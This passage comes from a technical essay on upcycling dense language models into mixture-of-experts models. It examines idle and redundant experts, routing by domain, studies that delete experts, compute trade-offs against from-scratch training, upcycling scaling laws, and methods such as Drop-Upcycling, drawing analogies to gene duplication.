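| Nonfunctionalization | ℓ(Eᵢ) ≈ ℓ(nothing) | The model can do without the expert |
| Continued redundancy | ℓ(Eᵢ) ≈ ℓ(Eⱼ) ≈ ℓ(F) < ℓ(nothing) | Any copy will do |
| Subfunctionalization | ℓ(Eᵢ) ≈ ℓ(F) < ℓ(Eⱼ) | The expert has kept an ability that its siblings have lost |
| Division with improvement | ℓ(Eᵢ) < ℓ(F) < ℓ(nothing) | The expert does part of the parent's work better than the parent did |
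| Neofunctionalization | ℓ(Eᵢ) < ℓ(F) ≈ ℓ(nothing) | The expert helps where the parent's layer did not |

Division with improvement corresponds to escape from adaptive conflict. In the earlier toy case, the parent outputs 2 for both tokens, while the correct outputs are 3 for A and 1 for B. The case would end in division with improvement if training continued until the router sent A only to expert 1, which outputs 3, and B only to expert 2, which outputs 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss on token A would be 0 for expert 1, 0.5 for the parent's layer, 2 for expert 2 and 4.5 for an empty slot, which outputs 0. Expert 1 is more accurate than the parent on A, but it performs a function that the parent already performed badly.

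An improved function is hard to distinguish from a new one, because the parent's layer usually helps at least a little on any token. Biologists have the same difficulty with enzymes whose weak side activity later becomes their main one.

In strict subfunctionalization, the copies divide the parent layer's functions without improving on any of them. Each token then goes to experts that process it no better than the parent's layer did, so the model should score no higher than its parent unless it gains from combining two experts' outputs or from changes in its other layers. If an upcycled model clearly beats its parent, training has therefore probably done more than divide the old functions among the experts.

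Removing one expert can also give a misleading picture of what it does, as can knocking out one copy of a duplicated gene. With top-2 routing, the other selected expert may compensate for the missing one, so a full test has to remove experts both individually and together. An expert that receives no tokens may still work, like an intact gene that no cell switches on. Distinguishing it from a broken expert would require forcing tokens through it.

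The tokens a router sends to an expert don't always show what that expert does best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares the routes that four MoEs chose for tokens with sampled alternatives for the same tokens. The chosen routes were good where the model was confident, but on harder tokens they were rarely among the routes with the lowest loss. An expert might therefore be better than the layer it was copied from at handling tokens the router seldom sends it.

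### Experts that go idle

In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues counted how often a naively upcycled model uses each of its experts. They started from a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, and made eight copies of the feed-forward layer in each of its 24 blocks. The upcycled model has 8.9 billion parameters and uses 2.6 billion for each token. They trained it on 500 billion tokens, and trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same design from scratch on the same number. Then they recorded which experts each model used for Japanese and English encyclopedia articles and web pages, and for source code.

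In the naively upcycled model, the router selected the same two experts in a layer whatever the text. Most of the others received few tokens or none, and routing did not clearly vary by domain in any layer. In the model trained from scratch, some experts received mostly Japanese text, while others received mostly English or code.

The model had a load-balancing loss, which is supposed to prevent this. But Nakamura and colleagues applied it globally, as a common software library does. It pooled the counts for each expert number across all layers, even though experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. The 24 layers have two places each, or 48 in total. If each of the eight expert numbers fills six of those places, the penalty is at its ideal value of 1 even though three quarters of the experts are idle.

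In a further test the group balanced each layer separately. After 40 billion tokens, the naively upcycled model spread its tokens almost evenly over the experts in every layer except the last. The from-scratch model still routed by domain. Yet for the upcycled model the training loss and the test scores were about the same with either kind of balancing. Bringing the idle copies into use had gained nothing measurable, which is what one would expect if they were still redundant. (Forty billion tokens is only 8% of the main training run, so the copies may have needed longer to become useful.)

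Other groups have seen the same collapse. *DivMoE* (2026) reports that a few experts dominated in its plain upcycling baseline. *Dense2MoE* (2026) describes a "winner-takes-all" collapse in models built from identical copies, where one expert receives most of the tokens. Both papers propose their own remedies, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. He and colleagues avoided dead experts by choosing a suitable balancing coefficient, so upcycling does not inevitably lead to collapse.

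Weight decay can do substantial damage to an idle expert over a long training run. The settings in *Drop-Upcycling* imply about 119,000 training steps with an average learning rate of about 0.00011 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the optimizer also applies the decay to unused experts, their weights shrink to about 27% of their original size by the end. An expert's output should shrink much more, since all three of its weight matrices shrink together. Unlike the damage to a disused gene, this would be easy to undo by multiplying the weights by 3.7.

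### Routing by domain

A model can also use all of its experts without dividing inputs among them by subject. Mixtral spreads most subjects over its experts in nearly the same way. In the first, sixteenth and last layers, Jiang and colleagues found one slight exception, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to how unlike ordinary language those problems are.

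Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, compared Mixtral with OLMoE, their own model, trained from scratch with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. They measured the share of each domain's tokens that each expert received. Even routing would give each expert 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. For specialized text, many OLMoE experts had shares far from 12.5%, and one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers. OLMoE spread general web text much more evenly. In Mixtral, the shares stayed close to 25% in every layer and every domain.

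Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that upcycling is the reason. If Mixtral's experts all began as copies of the same trained layer, they started at the same local optimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves), which may limit how far they can specialize. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two models also differ in the number and width of their experts and in their training data. That Mixtral was upcycled is also only an inference.

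The experiment in *Drop-Upcycling* supports the suggestion more strongly because its upcycled and from-scratch models had the same design and the same kind of data. It also shows that eight experts are enough for routing by domain. But its domains were very easy to tell apart, because Japanese and English text share few tokens. A router that responded only to individual tokens would also appear to route by domain.

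*RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the Mixtral analysis on a newer MoE, using about 10 million tokens from 16 collections of scientific, legal, web and other text, and again finds that routing varies little across domains. Weak domain routing can therefore arise without upcycling, unless the newer model was upcycled too.

Subject matter may be the wrong place to look for specialization. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) concludes that the experts in OLMoE's deeper layers mostly carry out narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and may do so for text from any field. Muennighoff and colleagues found similar specialists by looking at single words. In one middle layer, one expert handled most occurrences of "brother" and "daughter", and another handled names of countries and regions. An upcycled model could have divided its parent's work in similar ways even if its experts look alike when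 text is sorted by domain.

### Removing and swapping experts

Muennighoff and colleagues infer from OLMoE's routing that its experts have little overlap in knowledge. A later experiment that removed experts had less clear-cut results. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) used 500 tokens of encyclopedia text. Working in one layer at a time, they deleted up to seven of the eight experts active for a token, starting with those with the highest gate weights.

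In the first layer, deleting seven experts raised the average loss by only 0.028 nats (the usual unit of loss, based on natural logarithms). In the other layers tested up to the tenth, the increase was at most 0.083. In the last layer it was 0.431, which multiplies the perplexity by about 1.5. Even there, more than half of the tokens were almost unaffected, and most of the average increase came from a minority whose loss rose sharply.

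OLMoE's early layers thus route tokens strongly by domain, yet the model depends very little on the experts they select, at least for this text, which included no arXiv papers. Engmann and colleagues call this redundancy, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the experts duplicate one another. OLMoE does not rescale the remaining gate weights, so deleting the top seven experts removes most of what the layer adds to that token. The result may mean only that the model can do without one early feed-forward layer at one position, because later layers and neighbouring tokens compensate.

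Their main experiment tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and an upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba built from a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters. At 200 tokens per layer, they ranked the active experts by each of four overall statistics, such as how often the router selects them, and compared the damage from deleting the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked expert. They did this in five layers of each model. None of the 60 combinations gave a reliable difference, and all the effects were small (a Cohen's d below 0.23, meaning the average difference was less than a quarter of its standard deviation).

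In these models, how often an expert was used did not predict how much the model depended on it for the tokens it did receive. Low use alone is therefore weak evidence of nonfunctionalization, though researchers often treat rarely used experts as dispensable. The exception is an expert that receives no tokens, since deleting it can't change the model's output. The group deleted experts cumulatively only in OLMoE, so we can't tell from this experiment whether upcycled experts are more dispensable than those trained from scratch.

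Another experiment, in *UniPool* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison. It replaced the router with random selection in one layer at a time, covering every layer in the deeper half of three models. If the experts in a layer were still identical, random selection would not lower accuracy. Averaged over the layers and five tests, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 66.3% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 54.2% to 53.0% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 73.0% to 72.1% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

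The upcycled model lost the most, by a small margin, though it should have lost the least if a common origin made experts interchangeable. This is a poor test of exact copying, because the models differ in many other ways and Alibaba added randomness when it made the copies for Qwen1.5-MoE. But it gives some reason to doubt that experts in upcycled models are always easier to exchange.

The evidence on Mixtral is also mixed. Huang, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting about half of Mixtral's experts reduced its quality by about 8%, which is small for such a large cut but not negligible. In the ResMoE experiments, merging Mixtral's eight experts into two in most layers more than doubled its perplexity. Mixtral therefore needs more than one or two experts per layer, but these results don't show whether each expert matters for different inputs.

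The choice of which experts to delete matters less in Mixtral than in some other models. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) introduces a better way of choosing them. Its largest advantage over the best earlier method was 10.45% in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 1.61% in Mixtral. Mixtral's experts may be more interchangeable, but the smaller gain could also be due to its small number of experts. There are only 70 ways to keep four experts out of eight, and an earlier approach described in *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) tries them all. Keeping 30 experts out of 60 allows more than 10¹⁷ choices, so a less exhaustive search has many more ways to choose badly.

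*Mosaic Pruning* also points out that in most deletion studies, researchers usually choose which experts to delete by measuring the damage on general text. This favours keeping experts that are moderately useful everywhere over specialists that professional tasks depend on. Geneticists face a similar problem, because an organism missing a gene can seem healthy until its conditions change.

*HDA-MoE* (2026) replaces one selected expert with another that the router ranked just too low to select, so the layer still uses the same number of experts. Across four models, the layer's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 to the original when the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one. The paper takes this as evidence that lower-ranked experts are highly substitutable.

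The 0.949 similarity is less impressive than it looks, because most of it could come from the other selected experts, which stay in place. Suppose two experts have gate weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and outputs of equal length at right angles to each other. Replacing the second with an expert that has the same weight and an output of the same length, at right angles to both original outputs, still gives a similarity of 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.9.

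Comparing the outputs of whole experts on identical inputs shows more clearly how much they differ. *MASKerade* (2026) does this for four experts in the first layer of an upcycled Qwen3-1.7B that handles both images and text. Their outputs had average similarities of 0.70 for image tokens, 0.78 for the user's text and 0.72 for the model's replies. The experts have clearly diverged, but we would have to measure loss to find out whether any of them is better or worse than the parent on those tokens.

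A division of labour is easier to see when the experts did not start as copies of one trained layer. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) assembles an MoE from language models that were trained separately. When its experts were removed one after another, in two different orders, the perplexity moved each time towards that of the remaining expert. Each expert had its own function before the MoE existed, so this result does not show how identical copies would divide their work.

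### Why a better score is not a new function

Upcycled models often outperform their parents, but a higher score for the whole model doesn't show which expert, if any, gained a new ability. Mixtral solves 28.4% of the problems in the competition mathematics test MATH, compared with 12.7% for Mistral 7B, which is likely its parent or a close relative of its parent. On the programming test HumanEval, Mixtral scores 40.2% and Mistral 7B scores 26.2%. Mistral 7B could therefore already solve some problems of both kinds. The models also differ in other ways. Mixtral applies 13 billion parameters to each token instead of 7 billion, and Jiang and colleagues trained it on a larger proportion of multilingual text.

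Extra training can raise a model's score even without adding experts. Nakamura and colleagues also trained a dense model with 3.7 billion parameters, whose average on 12 Japanese and English tests was 38.7 after one trillion tokens and 41.1 after about two trillion. Part of that gain may come from the learning rate, which was still falling at the first measurement. However, Komatsuzaki and colleagues' dense T5 gained nothing from extra training, while the upcycled version improved.

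Added capacity is another explanation, as the collapsed model from *Drop-Upcycling* illustrates. It averaged 37.4 on the same 12 tests, compared with 32.5 for its dense parent, although two experts per layer processed nearly all the tokens. A layer that always uses the same two experts is close to an ordinary feed-forward layer of twice the width. The gain therefore depended on a wider layer and another 500 billion tokens of training, not on new functions in the six experts that were hardly ever used.

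Copied experts can also improve on the parent layer by dividing its old functions between them. In the toy case, two experts reduce the loss to zero on tokens that the parent handled badly, but neither gains a function that the parent lacked. Real language models presumably contain many similar compromises between functions. For example, a single layer has to process both code and prose, while separate copies can each specialize in one.

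The loss would fall under all three explanations and under neofunctionalization, so a lower loss doesn't show which is correct. Better evidence would be an ability that the parent lacked, that the model loses when one expert is removed, and that a dense model does not acquire from the same extra training. Even then, the attention layers may have learned much of the new ability. For example, an expert that the model needs for a new language might supply only the last step in processing that language.

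### Putting the parent's layer back

The comparison that would separate these cases is to run each expert and the dense parent's layer on the same tokens, in the same slot, and measure the loss. None of the studies described here does this, and there may be no published version. Several come close:

- Lo and colleagues gave the same tokens to all of Mixtral's experts and to the Mistral layer, but they compared how similar the outputs were, not which gave better predictions.
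- *SPRI* measures how far upcycled models depart from their dense parent, but only for the output of each model as a whole.
- *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) holds the set of deleted experts fixed and varies what fills their slots, for example a surviving expert. One could put the parent's layer there instead.

Upcycled training also changes the attention layers, so the parent's layer, when reinserted in an expert's slot, receives different vectors from those it learned to process. It might do badly for that reason alone, which would make every expert appear to have improved on it. One way to make the comparison fairer is to freeze everything except the experts and routers during upcycled training. Another is to train the reinserted layer briefly with the rest of the model frozen, though too much training would let it learn the expert's function as well.

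The test would take little compute. The 24-layer model in *Drop-Upcycling* has 192 expert slots, and each could hold any of its layer's eight experts, the parent's layer or nothing, which makes 1,920 cases to test. At a million tokens each, the test would process about 1.9 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the number used to train the model. Nakamura and colleagues have published their models, data and checkpoints, so other researchers could run it.

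The from-scratch model has no parent, so the same test on it would leave out the parent's layer and measure only how much the loss rises when one expert replaces another. If the loss rose less in the upcycled model after the same amount of training, and the router used all the experts in both models, that would be direct evidence that copied experts remain more interchangeable than experts with separate origins.

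## What starting from identical copies costs in later training

An upcycled model starts with everything its parent learned, so it begins well ahead of an MoE that starts from random weights. In most published comparisons, the from-scratch model catches up if training goes on long enough. How soon it catches up matters when choosing between the two methods, and may also show whether starting as identical copies holds the experts back.

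### Who pays for the parent

How much compute upcycling appears to take depends on whether the total includes training the dense parent. Wei and colleagues, who upcycled their own 13-billion-parameter model into the 146-billion-parameter Skywork-MoE, distinguish two cases. If the parent already exists, perhaps because someone else published it, the compute used to train it has already been spent, so only the further training counts. If a group trains a dense model just to upcycle it, the total should include both stages.

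A vision experiment by Komatsuzaki and colleagues shows how the choice can reverse the conclusion. They trained a dense model for seven passes through a large image collection, upcycled it and trained it for seven more. In one version, the experts take just enough tokens that each token gets one expert on average, so a pass takes about as much compute as it does for the dense model.

| Model | Passes after the parent exists | Passes including the parent | Accuracy on held-out images |
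|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent, trained further | 7 | 14 | 49.6% |
| Upcycled MoE | 7 | 14 | 51.9% |
| From-scratch MoE, short run | 7 | 7 | 50.4% |
| From-scratch MoE, long run | 14 | 14 | 54.8% |

Whether upcycling comes out ahead depends on whether the compute used to train the parent is counted. If it isn't, the fair comparison is with the short from-scratch run, which upcycling beats by 1.5 points. Counting it makes the long from-scratch run the fair comparison, and upcycling loses by 2.9 points.

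Wei and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from their results, in which C_dense is the cost of training the parent and C_MoE is the budget for training the MoE.

- If C_MoE is much smaller than C_dense, upcycle.
- If C_MoE is at least twice C_dense, train from scratch.
- If there is no dense model yet, train from scratch.

The rule is based on experiments with the same 0.3-billion-parameter models used to measure expert similarity. Training the dense model on 300 billion tokens took an amount of processor time C. An MoE takes about twice as long per token, because it applies about 1.7 times as many parameters and its experts add communication between processors. Training an MoE on 100 billion tokens therefore took about two thirds of C, and training it on 300 billion took about 2C. With 100 billion tokens, the MoE trained from scratch performed about as well as one upcycled from the dense model's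 100-billion-token checkpoint, and with 300 billion it beat every upcycled model.

The evidence for this rule is limited. The 100-billion-token checkpoint took only a third of C to train, so even the "smaller" MoE budget was twice the compute used to train that parent. Within that budget, the from-scratch model also overtook the model upcycled from the full 300-billion-token parent, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to the upcycled model's very low learning rate. The rule doesn't cover budgets between the two limits.

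When no dense model exists, the other evidence mostly agrees with the rule. Liew and colleagues used their fitted formulas to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between dense training and upcycled training. Even that division did worse than using all of it to train one model from scratch. Tao and colleagues likewise point out that the tokens used to train the dense model could have trained the MoE directly. For Marco-MoE, Jiang and colleagues already had a dense model, and they found that upcycling made the loss fall much faster.

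There is at least one counterexample. In *MoMa*, Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained models on mixed sequences of text and images. They started with a small seed model with one expert for text and one for images, then copied each expert into four. Including the computation used to train the seed, the from-scratch model needed 1.2 times as much computation as the copied model to reach the same loss when the seed had trained for 10,000 steps, and 1.16 times as much when it had trained for 20,000. The gap was still widening at the end of training.

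Lin and colleagues argue that a router has to divide up the token vectors before the model has learned useful ones, so it learns a poor division. A short seed stage without that problem gives the router better vectors to divide. The upcycled models also had a restarted learning-rate schedule and random noise in their routing, either of which could have contributed. But the seed stage was short, whereas a typical dense parent has been through a full training run, so the two results may both be right.

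### When from-scratch models caught up

With the parent treated as free, the best-known results still seem to conflict. They come from quite different experiments.

| | T5 Base | OLMo-1B | Skywork test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's parameters | 248 million | 1.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Parent's training | 1 million steps | 2 trillion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Experts per MoE layer | 32 | 8 | 8 |
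| Routing | Experts choose tokens in the encoder, top-2 in the decoder | Top-2 | Top-2 |
| From-scratch MoE drew level after | About 120% of the parent's training time | 25% of the parent's tokens | About 100% of the parent's tokens |

The T5 result comes from Komatsuzaki and colleagues. Muennighoff and colleagues ran the OLMo-1B experiment while designing OLMoE. They trained the upcycled model on another 610 billion tokens and trained an MoE of the same design from scratch on the same number. The from-scratch model caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and overtook it at around 600 billion.

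The 25% and 120% figures use different units. Muennighoff and colleagues describe 25% as a share of the parent's compute budget, but it is 500 billion tokens divided by two trillion, and each token takes more computation in the MoE. Based on the earlier parameter count, an MoE with eight experts and top-2 routing does about 1.75 times the parent's computation per token. The share of compute is therefore about 44%, which is closer to 120% but still below it.

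They also interpret the 120% in a way that overstates the benefit of upcycling. On their reading, if the parent was trained on two trillion tokens, an upcycled model trained on 0.4 trillion more would match a from-scratch model trained on 2.4 trillion. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues' graph plots both MoEs against the extra training time each has used, and the curves meet at about 120%. Both models had therefore used that much extra training time when they drew level, just as both of Muennighoff and colleagues' models had seen 500 billion tokens.

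Muennighoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the earlier catch-up. Their model is decoder-only, and its tokens choose experts rather than experts choosing tokens. Its parent was also heavily overtrained, on far more tokens than would make the best use of compute for a model its size. They suspect that the parent's weights were already so good for a dense model that little room remained for exploration.

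The OLMoE paper also mentions a practical drawback of upcycling, which is that the new model inherits choices from its parent that nobody can revise later. The parent, OLMo-1B, lacked a normalization step inside its attention layers, and its random starting weights came from a distribution that turned out to make training less stable. A group can add the missing step afterwards, but it can't change the parent's starting weights. This was a good reason to train the final OLMoE from scratch, especially since it was to train on five trillion tokens, 2.5 times as many as the parent. But it doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the from-scratch model in the comparison used the same poor settings.

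### The upcycling law, term by term

Liew and colleagues looked for a formula that would cover cases like these. They trained dense parents with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, saved them at several points, upcycled them and trained the results for different lengths of time. The loss on held-out text followed

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens the dense parent trained on, and D₂ is the number the upcycled model trained on afterwards. The logarithm is natural. A, E and the exponents α₁, α₂ and α₃ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

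E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Everything else on the right is the part that training can still reduce.

The factor A · D₁^(−α₁) represents the head start. It shrinks as D₁ grows, so a longer-trained parent gives the upcycled model a lower loss to begin with. (The full formula uses D₂ + 1 in place of D₂, so at D₂ = 0 the second factor is 1 and the loss depends only on the parent's training.)

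The factor D₂^(−α₂) describes the benefit of further training. Liew and colleagues call the remaining part, α₃ log D₁, the interaction. It has the opposite sign from α₂, so the longer the parent trained, the more slowly the loss falls as D₂ grows.

Including the interaction term cut the formula's typical error from 0.0095 to 0.0031 when predicting a result left out of the fit. This test used parents with 0.1 billion parameters, copied into eight experts with top-2 routing. A formula that added the head start to the effect of further training fitted less well than the one that multiplied them. Results were similar for Japanese text and source code.

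To compare models of different sizes, the group added a term for N₁, the parent's parameter count. The fitted version is

L = 16.3 · D₁^(−0.043) · D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 log D₁) + 8.53 · N₁^(−0.112) + 0.165

with 0.0008 standing for 0.000798. Suppose that the parent has seen 1 billion tokens. The factor in front of D₂ is then 6.7 and the exponent is about −0.068, so each doubling of D₂ reduces the first term by about 4.6%. If the parent has seen 50 billion tokens, the factor is only 5.7, but each doubling brings a reduction of about 4.4%. The slowdown is real in the fit but small.

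### What the threshold of 4 billion tokens means

An MoE trained from scratch on D tokens has its own fitted law:

L = 32.0 · D^(−0.161) + 7.05 · N₁^(−0.080) + 0.165

N₁ is the size of the dense model with the same layer dimensions. The from-scratch model starts far worse, but its exponent is more than twice as large.

Setting the two laws equal gives the point at which a from-scratch MoE should catch up with an upcycled one trained on the same number of MoE tokens. For a parent of 1 billion parameters, the published coefficients give roughly the following results.

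| Tokens the parent trained on | Tokens each MoE needs before they are level | As a share of the parent's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 150% |
| 10 billion | 7 billion | 70% |
| 50 billion | 26 billion | 52% |

Training the parent for longer keeps the upcycled model ahead for more tokens, but for a smaller share of the compute used to train the parent, so figures above and below 100% can both be correct. Liew and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the parent's training and size could explain why the T5 and OLMoE results differ.

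Their threshold D\* is the point at which the share is exactly 100%. A parent trains on D\* tokens, its upcycled version trains on D\* more, and a from-scratch MoE that trains on D\* tokens has the same loss:

L_scratch(D\*) = L_upcycled(D₁ = D\*, D₂ = D\*)

They give an approximate solution:

D\* ≈ 4 · (N₁/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N₁/10⁹)) billion tokens

For a parent with 1 billion parameters, the bracket equals 1, so D\* is 4 billion tokens. D\* is about 25 billion tokens for a parent with 0.1 billion parameters and about 1.2 billion tokens for one with 7 billion parameters, though the experiments included no parent that large.

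The exact value is uncertain. The two curves cross at a shallow angle, so solving the equation with the rounded coefficients gives about 3 billion tokens instead of 4 billion. At 10 billion tokens, the laws predict a loss of 2.29 when training from scratch and 2.31 after upcycling. The predicted difference stays below 0.02 between the crossing and 100 billion tokens, while the upcycling law's typical error in a validation test was 0.015.

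D\* is also of little use for the parents that people actually upcycle, because it is defined for cases where the parent's training and both MoE runs are equally long. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 4 billion tokens would be very poor, and OLMo-1B had seen 500 times as many. If the parent trained on a trillion tokens or more, as in both *Drop-Upcycling* and the OLMoE experiment, the upcycled model has a head start that this definition excludes. A from-scratch run that still trails at 500 billion tokens therefore need not contradict the threshold.

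For a parent the size of OLMo-1B trained on two trillion tokens, the full law predicts that a from-scratch model would still be slightly behind an upcycled one at 500 billion tokens, with a loss of 1.93 against 1.90. In the OLMoE experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues found the two level at that point. Taken literally, the published coefficients imply that the from-scratch model would never catch up. But the longest runs used to fit the law were about 74 billion tokens, so extrapolating from it can't settle what happens after hundreds of billions, and it agrees with the OLMoE result only in general direction.

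### Is it the copying?

The usual explanation for the slower progress is that copies of a well-trained layer are already close to the best weights, which makes it hard for them to diversify. Liew and colleagues offer this as intuition and say that the interaction term has no theoretical explanation yet. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest a similar idea as a possibility, while Wei and colleagues are more definite and build the explanation into their rule. *STAPLE* (2026), the most recent paper to rely on it, upcycles dense models by adding embedding modules instead of copied experts. It argues that cloned experts can stay functionally similar and so limit the gain from adding more.

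The explanation sounds convincing partly because "close to the best weights" could mean best for all the parent's tokens together or best for the tokens each copy receives. In the earlier toy case, the parent's weight was the best single value for tokens A and B together but wrong for each separately. Even if a parent's weights are the best for all its tokens together, its copies can still have much to gain on the tokens each receives. The explanation holds only if those gains are small or hard to reach from the parent's weights.

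Slower progress after longer training is also what ordinary training would produce without any copying. Suppose someone just continues to train a dense model whose reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α), where D is D₁ + D₂. Measured against D₂ alone, as in Liew and colleagues' law, the exponent at any moment is

α · D₂ / (D₁ + D₂)

When a dense model continues training, a larger D₁ lowers the effective exponent for D₂, because another billion tokens improve a model less when it has already seen many. With the fitted dense exponent of 0.088 and D₂ at 10 billion tokens, lengthening the earlier training from 1 billion to 50 billion tokens would reduce the effective exponent from 0.080 to 0.015. In the upcycling law, the same change reduces the exponent only from 0.068 to 0.065. The comparison is rough, because upcycled training raises the learning rate again and adds parameters. Still, the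 interaction term alone is not evidence that starting from copies creates a special difficulty.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea more directly, and the result went against the reasoning behind their own rule. They started with a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, already trained on a trillion tokens, and trained three versions of it further, one each on Chinese text, English text and code. Each version was trained on 100 billion tokens, with only its feed-forward layers updated. They then built one MoE from three copies of the Chinese version, three of the English version, one of the code version and one of the original model, and a second MoE from eight copies of the original.

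The varied experts started with a slight advantage, which shrank during training. After 90 billion tokens the difference in loss was below 0.01. Preparing those experts had cost as much as training the MoE on another 150 billion tokens, so the varied model had also benefited from far more training in total. If identical starting points were a serious obstacle, removing much of the likeness should have helped more than this. (Some experts were still identical triplets, and all eight had a common ancestor, so the test doesn't cover experts with unrelated weights.)

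Other results also fit the explanation poorly:

- The T5 parent's performance had levelled off before Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled it, so it too was near some optimum. Yet its upcycled version stayed ahead for much longer than OLMo-1B's.
- In a vision test, the same group upcycled a model after different amounts of dense training. After 200,000 further steps, the gain over continued dense training was fairly constant, whatever the age of the parent.
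- Muennighoff and colleagues added noise to the copied weights and, like the other groups that tried it, saw no improvement.
- Liew and colleagues found that the loss of upcycled models kept falling as they increased the number of experts from 4 to 32, which would be odd if the extra copies stayed redundant. But those parents were small and had seen only 2.3 billion tokens.

Differences in learning rate could instead explain part of the evidence. T5's schedule lowers the rate in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The upcycled model resumes this schedule at step one million, while a from-scratch model would begin at the start. After 250,000 steps each, the from-scratch model's rate would be √(1,250,000 / 250,000), or about 2.2, times the upcycled model's. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, the from-scratch model had a peak rate of 0.003, and the upcycled models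 had peaks between 0.0003 and 0.0018. The higher rates alone might explain why the from-scratch models gained ground in both experiments.

The learning rate can't explain the whole difference. Liew and colleagues tried three learning-rate settings for upcycled training, and the one they also used for from-scratch MoEs worked best. Their from-scratch models still improved faster. Starting from a trained dense model therefore seems likely to have some lasting disadvantage, but this could come from the attention layers and embeddings, which are also far from random, as easily as from the similarity of the experts. Vision models from Komatsuzaki and colleagues help separate these explanations because they kept the parent's other layers but started with random experts. If identical experts were the main handicap, the models with random experts should have overtaken those with copied experts, but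 they did not clearly do so within the experiment.

### Was the parent doing two jobs?

The biology of adaptive conflict suggests that the benefit of upcycling may depend on what the parent's layer was doing as well as how long it had trained. If experts resemble genes in this respect, upcycling should help most where one dense layer handled inputs that needed different treatment.

Lin and colleagues' experiments are relevant here, although most of them involve no copying. Using models with 1.4 billion active parameters and the same amount of computation per token, they compared eight experts that could each process any token with four reserved for text and four for images. They then calculated how much less computation each design needed than a dense model to reach the same loss.

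| | All tokens | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mixed experts | 3 times less | 3 times less | 2.8 times less |
| Four text and four image experts | 3.7 times less | 2.6 times less | 5.2 times less |

Both designs have eight experts, so the large gain on images can't come from extra parameters. Even a model with just one text expert and one image expert nearly matched the eight mixed experts on images. This would make sense if sharing a layer with text had been hurting performance on images. Text did slightly worse after the separation, perhaps because text tokens could be routed to only four experts. A conflict between two functions can evidently harm one much more than the other.

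The same experiments can't show that upcycling resolves such a conflict, because Lin and colleagues' seed model already had separate experts for text and images. The gain from copying those experts must have come from something else.

The test with Chinese, English and code experts comes closer, because copies of one layer could adapt to separate kinds of text before they were combined into the MoE. If these kinds of text had pulled the parent layer's weights in strongly conflicting directions, the adapted copies should have started with a clear advantage, but their advantage was slight. Either the conflict was mild, or ordinary upcycling resolved most of it within 90 billion tokens.

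If adaptive conflict matters, a dense parent trained on text and images should gain more from upcycling than from further dense training, and by a wider margin than a text-only parent of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The gain should also be largest on the inputs that the shared layer had handled worst. The scaling law doesn't make these predictions because it includes only amounts of training and model sizes, so it has the same exponents for both parents unless someone refits it for each kind of data.

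## Methods that make the copies differ at the start

If starting out identical holds copied experts back, making them differ before training should help. Engineers have tried several ways of doing this, and each attempt also tests whether the sameness does any harm. But changing a copy usually destroys some of what the original layer had learned, so a method helps only if the benefit of the difference outweighs that loss.

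### Re-randomizing half of each copy

Drop-Upcycling, which Nakamura and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, damages the copies on purpose. For each expert it takes three steps:

1. Copy the parent's feed-forward layer.
2. Pick a share r of the hidden units at random, with a separate draw for each expert.
3. Replace all the weights of those units, in all three matrices, with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the originals.

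*SPRI* writes the result for each matrix as

Wᵢ = Mᵢ ⊙ W + (1 − Mᵢ) ⊙ Rᵢ

where W is the parent's matrix, Rᵢ holds the random numbers, and Mᵢ is 1 for the weights of every unit that expert i keeps and 0 for the rest.

Because the method replaces whole units, the surviving ones work exactly as they did in the parent. With r = 0.5, any two experts share a quarter of the parent's units, or (1 − r)². The chance that a given unit is replaced in all eight experts is only 1 in 256, so the layer as a whole keeps nearly everything the parent had learned. But the router sends each token to only two experts. With normalized gate weights, their surviving units contribute (1 − r)F(x) on average, or half the parent's output, and the re-randomized units add noise.

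Noise upcycling is milder. It adds random numbers εᵢ to some of the copied weights and leaves the originals underneath:

Wᵢ = W + (1 − Mᵢ) ⊙ εᵢ

(This formula is partly a reconstruction, because the report on Alibaba's Qwen2 models, where the method comes from, does not fully specify the procedure.)

Nakamura and colleagues tried these starting points with the 1.5-billion-parameter parent described earlier, making eight experts per layer and training on 500 billion tokens.

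| Starting weights | Average score on 12 tests |
|---|---|
| Everything random (from scratch) | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 37.4 |
| Random experts, all else from the parent (r = 1.0) | 38.9 |
| Copies with noise | 39.1 |
| Copies with half their units re-randomized (r = 0.5) | 40.3 |

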